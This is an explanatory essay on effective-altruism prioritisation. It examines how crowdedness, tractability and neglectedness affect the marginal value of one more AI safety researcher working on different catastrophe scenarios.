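# Scenario importance and the marginal value of one more AI safety researcher

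## Importance, average value and marginal value

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, above all from causing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. People in the field work on different scenarios, which describe ways AI could lead to catastrophe. For example, a misaligned system, whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended, might take over, or a small group might seize power with AI's help. A scenario's importance is different from the good one more researcher would do by working on it, which economists call marginal value. Marginal value usually falls as more people join. People who choose careers or make grants in the field disagree about how much weight to give this decline.

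Both quantities came up in a 2022 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Jordan Taylor, a PhD student considering a move into AI safety, posted a table of the expected value of such a career under different opinions about AI and the long-term future. For the cases in which safety work plausibly matters, the table assumed a 10% chance that the research community averts a disaster that misaligned AI would otherwise cause. Taylor divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field to estimate one researcher's contribution.

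A commenter objected that dividing the total by the headcount gives the average value of the people in the field, while someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal value, which is the difference that joining would make. The commenter expected the marginal value to be smaller, because 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have.

### From average value to marginal value

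Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1,000 researchers together have a 10% chance of averting disaster, and that each doubling of their number adds one percentage point. The average contribution is 10 points divided by 1,000, or 0.01 points per researcher. Going from 1,000 researchers to 1,001 is only about 0.0014 of a doubling, so the next researcher adds about 0.0014 points, roughly a seventh of the average.

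| People in the field | Chance of averting disaster | Average share per person (points) | Added by the next person (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 0.032 | 0.0058 |
| 500 | 9% | 0.018 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.010 | 0.0014 |
| 2,000 | 11% | 0.0055 | 0.0007 |

The factor of seven comes from the assumptions and is not a fact about AI safety. If a field of N people has a total chance of P points and gains d points per doubling, the average share is P/N and the next person adds roughly 1.44 × d/N (1.44 is one divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The next person's contribution is therefore about 1.44 × d/P times the average share. This ratio depends on how large the gain from one doubling is relative to everything the field has achieved so far, and not separately on N.

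The commenter had a milder correction in mind. If disaster is likely when nobody works on safety, there is more probability to spread over the successive doublings, and if one more doubling cuts the remaining risk by 5 to 10%, the table's results would be similar but a bit smaller. The lower end of that range supports this. Suppose disaster was certain without the field and the field's 10% chance has brought the risk down to 90%. A 5% cut then removes 4.5 percentage points, and the next person adds about two-thirds of the average share. With a 10% cut, the next person adds about a third more than the average, which is possible only if some earlier people each achieved less than the newcomer will. That is hard to reconcile with the commenter's own remark about 500 people and 1,000.

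Taylor accepted the point and added a correction factor to the spreadsheet behind the table. It assumes that the contribution of each added researcher decays exponentially, and it sets the rate of decay from the answer to a question about the effect of halving the size of the community. If the answer is that half the people would keep nine-tenths of the chance, as in the table above, an exponential curve fitted to that answer gives the next person about 0.00055 points. That is an eighteenth of the average, whereas equal gains per doubling gave a seventh. Two people who agree about the effect of halving the field could therefore still differ by a factor of two and a half about the value of one more person, because they chose different curves.

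Another reader, who admitted to not having read the post, thought all this "more than a little nitpicky". Part of the complaint was that nobody knows the shape of the curve relating talent to safety. It could bend oddly, and in places each new person could add more than the last. A brilliant researcher might never solve the problem alone, while a whole organisation might. Someone who thinks that no present approach works would not expect seven doublings of the same effort to change much, though some particular arrangement of a hundred times the talent might. These are fair points about the correction, but they don't justify dividing by the headcount, which is also a guess about the curve. It assumes that the next person will add exactly as much as the average person has.

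Marginal value can also be higher than average value. If a task needs ten people and nine would achieve nothing, the tenth adds the whole benefit, which is ten times the average. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, make a related criticism of how effective altruists assess charities, which they call the problem of marginalism. They argue that the assessments presuppose something about the size of the benefits that is false in many contexts. Still, people usually presume that marginal value is lower than average value. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, the average value of work in an area is close to 10 units and one more person adds 5, so that person should decide whether to join based on the 5.

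The table also averaged over researchers' ability, which is easier to defend. A small fraction of researchers probably does most of the important work, so the median researcher achieves much less than the mean. Taylor used the mean because newcomers do not yet know where in the distribution they will fall, though considering their own strengths may tell them. This is a reasonable way to treat uncertainty about one's own ability, but it does not account for crowding, since a newcomer of average ability still arrives after everyone else.

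*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) builds on the commenter's suggestion with a calculator based on a percentage cut in risk for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Hazem was a first-year university student weighing the same career. The default cut is 5%, the bottom of the range in the 2022 comment. In this model, a new graduate with 3.6 working years before the arrival of human-level AI contributes about 1.7 years of research, adjusted for inexperience, to a field total of roughly 15,000. That is about 0.00016 of a doubling, which at 5% cuts the risk by about eight parts in a million. Further adjustments include crediting the newcomer with only 30% of the effect, because someone equally good might otherwise have filled the job. After these adjustments, the career is equivalent to giving $5.1 million a year to the charities that GiveWell recommends.

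That dollar figure deserves little trust. The calculation used a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, which the post credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Hazem later admitted that this was an error (the group's 2022 estimate was 25%) and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The reported results are also odd, because lowering the cut per doubling from 5% to 3% takes the answer from about $5 million a year to $1 million, when a model of this kind should give about $3 million. The form of the calculation is still right for the decision, because it starts from existing effort and estimates what a little more would add. Its weak point is the 5%, which began as a hypothetical in a forum comment and which, as Hazem says, nobody has measured.

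### From importance to the value of working on a scenario

People arguing about averages can overlook an earlier mistake, which is to infer how much good it does to work on a scenario directly from how much the scenario matters.

*Importance, neglectedness, tractability*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, describes an area's importance as how much better the world would be if all the problems in it were solved. A scenario's importance is its probability multiplied by what is at stake. It does not depend on whether anyone can do anything about the scenario or on how many people are already trying.

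Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves, and it can outweigh every other factor. In Hazem's account, whether the whole field of about 1,100 people lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points or by 3 depends almost entirely on the assumed risk reduction per doubling (the higher figure also needs a risk well above the calculator's default). Someone could be quite sure of a scenario's importance and still misjudge the value of the work by a factor of a hundred.

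Crowdedness is how many people or how much money a problem already has, and neglectedness is its inverse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that takeover by a misaligned system is five times as important as a seizure of power by a small group, that 1,000 people work on takeover and 50 on seizures of power, and that doubling the effort would solve the same fraction of either problem. One more person is a twenty times larger addition to the group of 50 than to the group of 1,000, so the next person does about four times as much good on the less important scenario. If seizures of power were also ten times harder to make progress on, the next person would do more good on takeover. A ranking by importance alone would be the same in both cases, which is why *Thinking at the margin* warns that the area that should receive the most resources overall may not be the best place for the next unit.

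Crowdedness can be measured in more than one way. Taylor divided by the number of people, whereas the commenter and Hazem used cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, so research finished years ago still counts. In a fast-growing field the two measures can diverge, because the number of people may double in a few years without cumulative effort doubling at the same rate.

A large absolute value does not settle a choice between careers either. A reader of the 2022 table pointed out that very high numbers for AI safety give no reason to prefer it to other work aimed at the long-term future, such as biosecurity or AI policy, because the same enormous stakes raise the numbers for that work too. Taylor agreed, and said the intended comparison was with an ordinary career in academia. Four years later, Michael Dickens made a similar point under Hazem's post, saying that a comparison with other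 ways of helping the long-term future would be more useful than one with GiveWell's charities. The high values in both calculations came mostly from the size of the stakes, which is least helpful for choosing among the options that someone already worried about the long-term future is likely to be considering.

### The origin of the ITN framework

The ITN framework, which compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, is the usual tool for keeping these quantities apart. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grant-making research project that later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it, renaming importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

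In that version, multiplying the three factors gives marginal value, the good done per extra person or dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines solvability as the fraction of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, while *Against neglectedness* (Arepo, 2017) expresses it as the percentage solved per percentage increase in resources. Both definitions use proportional increases, which take more people in a crowded field than in a less crowded one, so crowdedness has to enter as a separate factor. If tractability instead means the progress that one more person would make, it already accounts for crowdedness, and multiplying by neglectedness would count crowdedness twice.

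Most people who use the framework never put numbers into it, and its terms are now used loosely. Elmore (2025), in *EAs forgot what "marginal" means*, complains that effective altruists now say "marginal" when they mean the best thing for anyone to do. Her example is the advice to keep quiet about AI safety while rising through government, which people still repeat as if what was plausible for one more person six years earlier were permanently true. She also objects to treating a predicted future as the baseline. This objection matters for any crowding correction, which lowers the estimated value of joining a problem to account for present or expected effort, because expected effort can only be forecast, not counted like present effort. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that the disagreement seemed to be less about a word than about which actions people expect to work. He may be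 right about some of her cases, but advice that depends on how many others are following it does go out of date as more people follow it.

People who accept the distinction between average and marginal value still draw four different conclusions about crowded scenarios. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a separate factor in its estimate, so that, other things equal, a scenario loses value for the next person as others take it up. Arepo thinks this gives neglectedness more weight than anyone has justified. tlevin (2022) argues in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* that people should start with the most important problem, and that the good reason to leave it is a difference in personal fit that outweighs the difference in importance. Personal fit here means how productive a particular person would be in one kind of work compared with another. *When is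 AI safety research harmful* argues that added effort can have negative value, because research may reduce a system's risk to just below what its developers will tolerate, and they then release it while it is still far too dangerous.

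## The case for discounting crowded scenarios

The first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities, leaving less valuable ones for those who come later. 80,000 Hours therefore rates a problem lower when more effort is already going into it. For example, mass childhood vaccination is extremely effective, but governments and several large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor.

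80,000 Hours accepts that this reasoning works only if others have passed over the problem for bad reasons, such as caring too little about future generations. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness would closely track marginal value if other people spread their effort at random, but does so less when they choose with some thought.

Two invented scenarios illustrate how large the correction can be. Scenario A has an importance of 10 and has 500 researchers working on it, while scenario B has an importance of 2 and has 50. A is therefore five times as important as B and ten times as crowded.

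### Three ratios

The 80,000 Hours formula gives the good done by one more person as a product of three ratios:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in people) × (% increase in people / extra person)

The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in people" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra person. The same formula works for money, with dollars in place of people.

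Neglectedness, the third ratio, is the percentage increase in resources from adding one person, or 100 divided by the number of people already there. One more person is a 0.2% increase for A's group of 500 and a 2% increase for B's group of 50. If 1% more people would solve another 0.1% of either problem, A's next researcher would solve 0.02% of a problem worth 10, or 0.002 units of good. B's next researcher would solve 0.2% of a problem worth 2, or 0.004 units, which is twice as much good even though B is the less important scenario.

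By 80,000 Hours' standard, B's twofold advantage over A is too small to separate them. The organisation converts the three factors into scores that can be added, with two points standing for a factor of ten. On that scale, A leads by 1.4 points on importance and trails by 2 on neglectedness, which puts B ahead by 0.6. The organisation treats a gap of 3 points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only from 4 points, a hundredfold difference. A difference in crowdedness alone would have to be about 50 people against 5,000 to justify that much confidence.

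Cotton-Barratt (2014) reached nearly the same formula by another route in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which considers a single problem when nobody knows how much work it will take. If the problem might as easily need a hundred person-years as ten or a thousand, each doubling of total effort has about the same chance of solving it. The chance that the next unit of effort solves it is then k/z, where z is all the effort so far and k is a constant. Multiplying by the benefit of a solution gives importance × k × 1/z, where k corresponds to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors and took the match as some evidence that they are robust. This evidence is fairly weak, because the 1/z follows directly from the assumption about difficulty.

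The derivation also suggests that tractability matters less than the other two factors. In this model, k depends only on the logarithm of how much more work the problem might need. Someone who thinks the problem could need up to a million times the effort so far, rather than up to ten times, should lower k by a factor of only six, if the overall chance of success stays the same. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) comes to a similar conclusion. Kwa starts from a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such opportunities are rare.

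A hundredfold range is still wide enough to change the result of a close comparison. B loses its advantage over A if doubling the effort would solve half as much of B as of A. In *ITN 201* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob also complains that people apply Kwa's rule of thumb where it doesn't belong. There can be a limit to what an approach can achieve, however much money it gets. Vaintrob thinks, for instance, that no amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero.

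Cotton-Barratt's z is cumulative effort, while the 80,000 Hours version uses the people or money going in now. The two give different ratios when scenarios grow at different rates. Suppose A had grown by 25% a year and B had doubled every year. A would have received about 2,500 person-years of work and B about 100, so by cumulative effort A would be 25 times as crowded rather than ten times. B's growth also means that more people will join it, which counts against joining it now. 80,000 Hours has no general method for this, but suggests considering future resources as well as current ones.

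### Counting crowding twice, or not at all

Under the rival definition, tractability is the share of a problem that one more person or dollar would solve. Kwa calls this absolute tractability. It equals tractability in the 80,000 Hours sense multiplied by neglectedness, so it is 0.02% for A and 0.2% for B. Because it already includes neglectedness, marginal value is importance multiplied by absolute tractability.

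Either definition works if people use it consistently. When they take tractability from one definition and the rule about neglectedness from the other, they get badly wrong results.

| Measure of tractability | Neglectedness as a separate factor | Result for the next researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved per 1% more people | Yes | B does 2 times as much good as A |
| Share solved per extra person | No | B does 2 times as much good as A |
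| Share solved per extra person | Yes (crowding counted twice) | B appears to do 20 times as much as A |
| Share solved per 1% more people | No (crowding left out) | A appears to do 5 times as much as B |

The two wrong answers differ by a factor of 100 and err in opposite directions. The third row shows what happens when someone asks an expert how much one more researcher could achieve on A, then marks A down for being crowded. In the fourth row, someone has heard that a proper measure of tractability makes neglectedness redundant, so they drop neglectedness but keep using tractability scores based on doublings.

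The double counting is harder to notice without numbers. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours described how it happens in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016). A cause that scores well on neglectedness can also score well on importance, because the problem remains serious when nobody has dealt with it, and on tractability, because the most promising approaches are still untried. Most of the case for the cause then rests on the single observation that it is neglected. Wiblin suggests rating each factor while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how tractable a cause is compared with others that are equally neglected. For A and B, that means asking which would make faster progress if both had 500 people.

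80,000 Hours later replaced its qualitative solvability score with the present definition based on doublings, a change it announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. That makes it easier to tell whether a figure already includes crowding, but it brings an objection of its own. *Against neglectedness* points out that the middle terms of the formula cancel whatever values they have, so the real values of "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" seem to make no difference to the answer. Tractability is also undefined when nobody works on a problem, since any effort is then an infinite percentage increase. (80,000 Hours gets round this by assuming that at least $1 million is going to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.)

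The terms in the formula do cancel, so it is true by definition, whether or not returns diminish. If returns did not diminish, 1% more people would solve ten times as large a share of A as of B, because 1% of A's researchers is five people and 1% of B's is half a person. That would exactly offset A's lower neglectedness. The discount for crowding comes from assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that 1% more people would solve the same share of a problem however crowded it is, and this assumption needs an argument.

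### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt models areas that contain many different one-off problems, with a research field as the main example. Each problem has a difficulty, which is the work needed to solve it, and a benefit. The model assumes that the difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that a problem's benefit is not significantly correlated with its difficulty, and that no single benefit is far larger than the rest.

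Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one person-year each, ten that take about ten, and ten that take about a hundred, and that a problem's benefit is unrelated to its difficulty. If researchers start with the easiest, the first group takes 10 person-years, the second 100 and the third 1,000, but each group yields about the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in work therefore yields about the same gain. If the problems are instead spread evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, every doubling of work also yields about the same gain, and the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total already done.

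Researchers don't work from the easiest problem to the hardest, so Cotton-Barratt checked two extremes, with real research somewhere between them. If researchers knew everything, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the work. The ratio of benefit to difficulty also ranges over several orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning applies. If researchers knew nothing, they might work equally on every problem at once. The easiest would still be solved first, but work would accumulate on the others in the meantime, so returns would diminish a little more slowly.

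An example with 100 problems of equal benefit shows the size of the difference. The first has a difficulty of 1 and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. Under exactly logarithmic returns, the value of the next unit of effort would fall by a factor of 5 between 200 and 1,000 units, and by a factor of 2 between 1,000 and 2,000. When people work on all the problems in parallel, they have solved 16 after 200 units and 58 after 1,000, and the value falls by a factor of about 4 over the first interval and 1.4 over the second. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor for the second interval is 1.9. Solving the original 100 strictly in order of difficulty gives factors of 4.6 and almost exactly 2.

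Cotton-Barratt is sceptical that the slower decline is real. It depends on the list of problems running out, so that everyone concentrates on the few that remain. A few projects do run out of problems, perhaps including the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics, but work in most fields raises more questions than it settles. AI safety is probably one of those fields, given how often new systems bring new problems.

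The approximation is also poor at the start of a field. If researchers solve the same list of 100 problems in order, the next problem has a difficulty of 1.05 after one unit of effort and about 2 after twenty units. The value of the next unit therefore falls by only about half, compared with 95% under the logarithmic rule. The advantage of adding a researcher to a scenario with three people, rather than one with sixty, may be much smaller than the formula suggests.

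The logarithmic model can also fail because of its assumptions about the problems themselves. If the easy problems also bring the largest benefits, returns fall faster than logarithmically, and if the hard problems do, returns fall more slowly. If one discovery is worth far more than all the others, progress comes in a jump instead of a smooth curve. In repetitive work, progress can be roughly proportional to spending, as in Kwa's example of paying to haul away a huge pile of rubbish from a back garden. If a problem has no plan of attack, like teleportation, doubling the effort achieves almost nothing.

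A commenter on Kwa's post called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing specific about the problem. Sometimes people know enough to do better. When COVID emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Even so, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million was obviously not going to produce a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

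*Against neglectedness* suggests that work on some problems may yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place, and that getting the design of a safe AI exactly right could be one of them. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, and people know how much, every hour contributes equally and crowding hardly matters. If they don't know how much, the argument about a single problem of unknown difficulty applies, and the chance that the next unit of effort completes the job falls as effort accumulates. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds that the more uncertain people are about the difficulty, the less likely they should think it is that their own effort will make the difference. Its examples include open questions in AI alignment.

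Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, compared the logarithmic rule with figures on drug approvals, falling production costs and the history of research, and found that they broadly support it. But these figures are averages over large areas, so the rate of decline in a given field could be higher or lower.

### Other rates of decline

In a more general model, marginal value is proportional to n^(−η), where n is crowdedness and η sets how steeply value falls as n grows. If η = 0, crowding doesn't affect marginal value. If η = 1, returns are logarithmic, so doubling the number of people halves the value of adding one more.

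Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model donations to the charities GiveWell recommends. At that rate, doubling the scale lowers marginal value by only 23%. Coefficient Giving says the decline is this slow because a bednet charity, for instance, can spend an extra $10 million almost as effectively by expanding to a place with slightly less malaria. Research has no obvious equivalent, because nobody gains from a second solution to the same problem. So 0.375 is more useful as an example of slow decline than as an estimate for AI safety.

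η depends on how many good opportunities remain once the best are taken. Suppose the number of openings in which a researcher would do at least x amount of good is proportional to x^(−α). This is a Pareto distribution, in which a few openings do a lot of good and most do little. If researchers always take the best opening left, the value of adding one more researcher to the first n is proportional to n^(−1/α), so η is 1/α.

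With α = 1, accepting work that is half as good makes room for twice as many people, and returns are logarithmic. The list of 100 problems behaves this way, since solving every problem up to a given difficulty takes total effort of about 20 times that difficulty. An η of 0.375 corresponds to an α of about 2.7, where accepting work that is half as good makes room for more than six times as many people. Someone who thinks AI safety depends on a few breakthroughs of unknown difficulty therefore has reason to set η near 1, while a grantmaker with a long queue of decent projects has reason to set it lower.

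For two scenarios, the rule is that A's next researcher does more good than B's when

importance of A / importance of B > (crowdedness of A / crowdedness of B)^η

This assumes that the first researcher on either problem would solve the same share of it. In the example, the left side is 5 and the right side is 10^η.

| η | Fall in marginal value when the number of people doubles | Good done by A's next researcher compared with B's |
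|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5 times as much |
| 0.375 | 23% | 2.1 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.6 times as much |
| 0.70 | 38% | The same |
| 1 | 50% | Half as much |

The two scenarios tie at an η of about 0.70. Two people who agree on how important A and B are, and on how many researchers each has, could still give a newcomer opposite advice if one puts η at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. But as long as η is no higher than 1, crowding cannot outweigh a difference in importance that is larger than the difference in crowdedness. If A were twenty times as important as B and ten times as crowded, it would be the better choice at every rate in the table.

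### How many people each scenario should have

The next researcher should join B, but this doesn't mean that researchers in general should leave A for B. Under logarithmic returns, the next person's contribution is proportional to 10/a on A and 2/b on B, where a and b are the numbers of people on each. Moving people stops helping once these two values are equal, which happens when the number of people on each is proportional to its importance. Of the 550 researchers in the example, about 458 should work on A and 92 on B.

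Even after a full correction for crowding, A should therefore have more than four-fifths of the researchers, and only 42 people should move from A to B. Moving them would do about as much good as adding 17 new researchers to A without moving anyone. If nobody can move, the first 50 newcomers should join B, which brings it to 100 people. After that, five should join A for every one who joins B.

The same calculation favours A more strongly when returns fall slowly. At an η of 0.375, the best split is about 543 people on A and 7 on B, so B is already overstaffed and the next person should join A. Both splits assume that everyone would be equally productive on either scenario, which isn't true of real people. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group of people who coordinate think this way, by working out the ideal allocation and which direction the present one should move, instead of each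 looking for the single most pressing problem.

### Neglected fields with crowded parts

AI safety is a small field compared with, say, global health, and people often call it neglected. That may be a good reason to enter the field, but it doesn't help anyone choose what to work on within it. If A and B get the same neglectedness score because both belong to a neglected field, the comparison depends only on importance. A then appears five times better than B, when under logarithmic returns B is twice as good as A. On the 80,000 Hours scale, A and B combined, with 550 people, would score about 6.5 for neglectedness. Separately, A scores 6.6 and B scores 8.6.

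This mistakenly applies a score for the whole field to a decision about one of its parts. When a popular area has neglected parts, *ITN 201* recommends treating the neglected part as a separate problem and assessing both its importance and its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours likewise says that the two have to describe the same problem, because their ratio is what matters.

Mixing levels the other way inflates a score. Suppose someone credits B with the importance of both scenarios, reasoning that everything in AI safety is connected, but counts only B's 50 researchers. B then appears six times as good as it is. Vaintrob calls this "mismatched boundaries" and gives the example of improving institutional decision-making. The importance of that goal includes everything that would follow from better decisions, but the headcount often includes only people who describe their work by that name.

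Vaintrob also shows how a vague boundary can make the same work look better. Redefining a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes 100,000 more in an active war zone, whom it has little hope of reaching, raises its importance about a thousandfold. Anyone who then assumes that tractability can't fall by more than a factor of 100 will conclude that the project is now at least ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people. Broadly described scenarios, such as preparing the world for very rapid AI progress, are open to this inflation.

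A may be too broad to treat as one unit. Suppose half its importance lies in a part with 400 researchers and the other half in a part with 100. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next person in the smaller part does four times as much good as the next person in the larger one, and a quarter more than the next person on B. Calling A crowded can therefore be as misleading as calling AI safety neglected. Dividing A evenly would not change the result, because ten parts with a tenth of the importance and 50 people each would have the same ratio of importance to researchers as the whole.

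Dividing the field more finely has a drawback, because work on one part often helps another. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and notes that it can be substantial, as when general biomedical research contributes to the study of ageing. If a tenth of the work on A also helped with B, B would effectively have 100 people working on it instead of 50. That would erase B's advantage, and the next researcher would add slightly more value in A, since a tenth of their work would also help B.

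## The case that neglectedness is a weak guide

So far we have taken the 500 researchers on A and the 50 on B as given, without asking why A attracted ten times as many. Some of them may have chosen A because they knew something about it that a newcomer doesn't. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a 2018 forum post by sbehmer, starts from this possibility and argues that even if returns diminish in every cause, the next person or dollar won't necessarily do more good in a more neglected one.

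### When other people are well informed

Sbehmer begins with an extreme case, in which all other donors share the newcomer's values, know the facts and give wherever the next dollar does the most good. These donors would move money to whichever cause offered more per dollar until every funded cause was equally good at the margin, whether it had $1 million or $1 billion. A cause would have no funding only if even its first dollar would achieve less than a dollar elsewhere, so a donor who chose the most neglected causes would be choosing the worst ones. Sbehmer thinks that choosing between causes that effective altruists already regard highly may come close to this case.

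The post also has a model for less extreme cases. A cause's merit, meaning its importance and tractability together, has a part p that the newcomer can see and a part u that the newcomer can't. The unseen part can be positive or negative and averages zero. If other people have put n units of resources into the cause, then

impact = (p + u) × ln(n)

marginal value = (p + u) / n

The second line is the slope of the first. Returns in this model are logarithmic, so they diminish for every cause. The newcomer has to guess u, and the number of people already working on the cause may help.

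If others chose at random, n would reveal nothing about u. The best guess for u would be zero, the expected marginal value would be p/n, and the newcomer should apply the full crowding correction. If others know something about u and act on it, crowded causes will tend to have more unseen merit than empty ones, which partly offsets the division by n. Sbehmer writes neglectedness as 1/n and finds that a small increase in it raises expected marginal value at the rate

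p + E[u] + (1/n) × (change in E[u] per unit of neglectedness)

where E[u] is the expected unseen merit of a cause with that p and that level of neglectedness. The last term is negative, because more neglected causes have less unseen merit, and E[u] averages out to zero across causes. Neglectedness still counts for something, but on average for less than the p it would count for if others chose at random. In the extreme case it counts for nothing, since n is then proportional to p + u and the two cancel.

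The newcomer estimates that A has five times the merit of B, while the crowd's behaviour suggests ten times. Someone who trusts the crowd completely should expect the next researcher to do equal good on either. Giving the two estimates equal weight puts the ratio at about seven, which shrinks B's advantage from 2 times to 1.4. Deferring to the crowd therefore leaves more of the decision to personal fit, but no weighting of the two estimates gives A the advantage.

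The claim about empty causes is weaker than the rest. In the model, the marginal value of any cause with positive merit grows without limit as n approaches zero, so well-informed donors would never leave such a cause empty. The claim holds only if the first dollar has a finite return, which is realistic but inconsistent with the formula.

The equilibrium also depends on other people adjusting for neglectedness, which it is supposed to make unnecessary. If researchers all joined whichever scenario they thought most important and ignored how many were already there, the next person would again do better to join a less crowded one. The equilibrium is more plausible for money than for people. Donny Feng, who restated the case against neglectedness in April 2026, points out that funders can move capital quickly, whereas talent varies and takes time to develop, so mismatches in talent last longer.

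### Why a scenario has few people

Sbehmer advises looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to merit. The main example, a difference in values, comes from *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a set of 80,000 Hours research notes by Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that someone who cares about an outcome K times more than society does should expect about K times the return from investing in it, other things equal.

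Suppose someone cares ten times more than society about preventing animal suffering. If society is indifferent between a basket of ordinary goods and ten units of prevented suffering, the two should cost about the same. This person values one unit as highly as the basket, so the price of one basket buys them ten baskets' worth of good. Sbehmer's model gives a matching result. The full correction applies again if the newcomer replaces a cause's actual neglectedness with a prediction based on the difference in values, as long as that difference is unrelated to u.

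The argument works for opportunities that society almost takes up, but not for ones that nobody has seriously considered, which could be arbitrarily bad. 80,000 Hours says the relevant difference is between a person's values and those of whoever cares least about the cause but still finds it worth investing in, rather than those of society as a whole.

If most people give little weight to future generations, this could explain why AI safety as a whole gets less effort than it deserves, which is a good reason to trust neglectedness when deciding whether to enter the field. But people choosing between AI scenarios mostly care about the same things, so values explain much less about why one scenario has more researchers than another, and are a poor reason to trust neglectedness when making that choice.

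Within the field, work can still be neglected for other reasons unrelated to its merit. *Neglectedness is not enough* cites social incentives, since people can respectably spend a career failing to solve climate change but find it much harder to do so with a problem that few others consider important. Few people might study seizures of power through AI because the subject sounds like an accusation, or because AI companies won't pay for research that treats their own leaders as the threat. Neither reason would show that the work is unimportant, although hostility from companies could make its findings harder to use. Governments might also neglect a scenario because dealing with it conflicts with another goal. Carl Shulman gives the example of racing to build AI, and notes that even Covid-19 does not seem to have ended the neglect of catastrophic pandemics.

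If a scenario is neglected because it is new, the neglect is also weak evidence about whether another researcher would be useful there. A commenter under sbehmer's post compared charities with the stock market, where a low price means that many experts have looked at a company and valued it poorly. In a community as small as effective altruism, low funding may mean that almost nobody has looked. Neglect would be much stronger evidence against a scenario if ten capable researchers had each spent six months on it, found nothing useful to do and left. Neglect caused by a shortage of skills is harder to interpret. If B needs lawyers and the field consists mostly of machine learning engineers, the lack of people working on B is encouraging for a lawyer but a reason for caution for another engineer.

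### Increasing returns

Sbehmer also doubts that returns always diminish. In a competitive market, a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows can expand, undercut its rivals and take their customers, so firms that survive side by side have usually grown past that stage. Charities may not grow past it, because they depend on donors to fund their expansion. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, might, because many of its donors would give more if it became more cost-effective. A climate research institute that would be far more productive at ten times its size may never persuade enough donors to pay for the expansion.

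Politics provides the clearest thresholds. If a law needs 51 of 100 votes in parliament, winning the first 50 changes nothing, the 51st brings the whole benefit, and a 52nd adds nothing. A commenter on the post suggested that social norms can behave similarly, changing easily only once a critical mass rejects them. Uncertainty smooths political thresholds less than those in research, because campaigners usually know how many votes they need. Early support for a law can therefore be nearly worthless unless others follow, and someone who joins when the supporters are close to a majority may do more good than any of the first few did.

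Feng thinks returns diminish reliably when benefits are modular, additive and independent of one another, as with bednets. Returns can increase when large costs come before any benefit, when people learn from experience, or when each adopter makes earlier adoption more valuable. Feng counts AI safety laws among the standards that become more effective as they spread. The main example is solar power, which supplies about 7% of the world's electricity and is, in Feng's view, at the start of its rapid growth. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Those figures show that plenty remains to be built, but not that a philanthropist's next million dollars would do more for solar than for geothermal energy, Feng's neglected alternative.

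The abolition of slavery raises the same difficulty. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) credits it to mass mobilisation and a broad coalition, including Quakers and evangelical Christians, rather than to the choice of an obscure cause. The coalition's success shows that a crowded movement can achieve an enormous amount in total, but not how much the last supporters added, which is what someone thinking of joining needs to know.

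A cause can also have too few people working on it. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and whose neglect at first looked like an advantage. But the first people to take up such a problem have to build the knowledge from scratch, often start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. Saulius considers this a minor argument against starting new causes, and one that the value of the information gained can outweigh. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry lists such cases as an exception to the general rule that more neglected causes are more promising.

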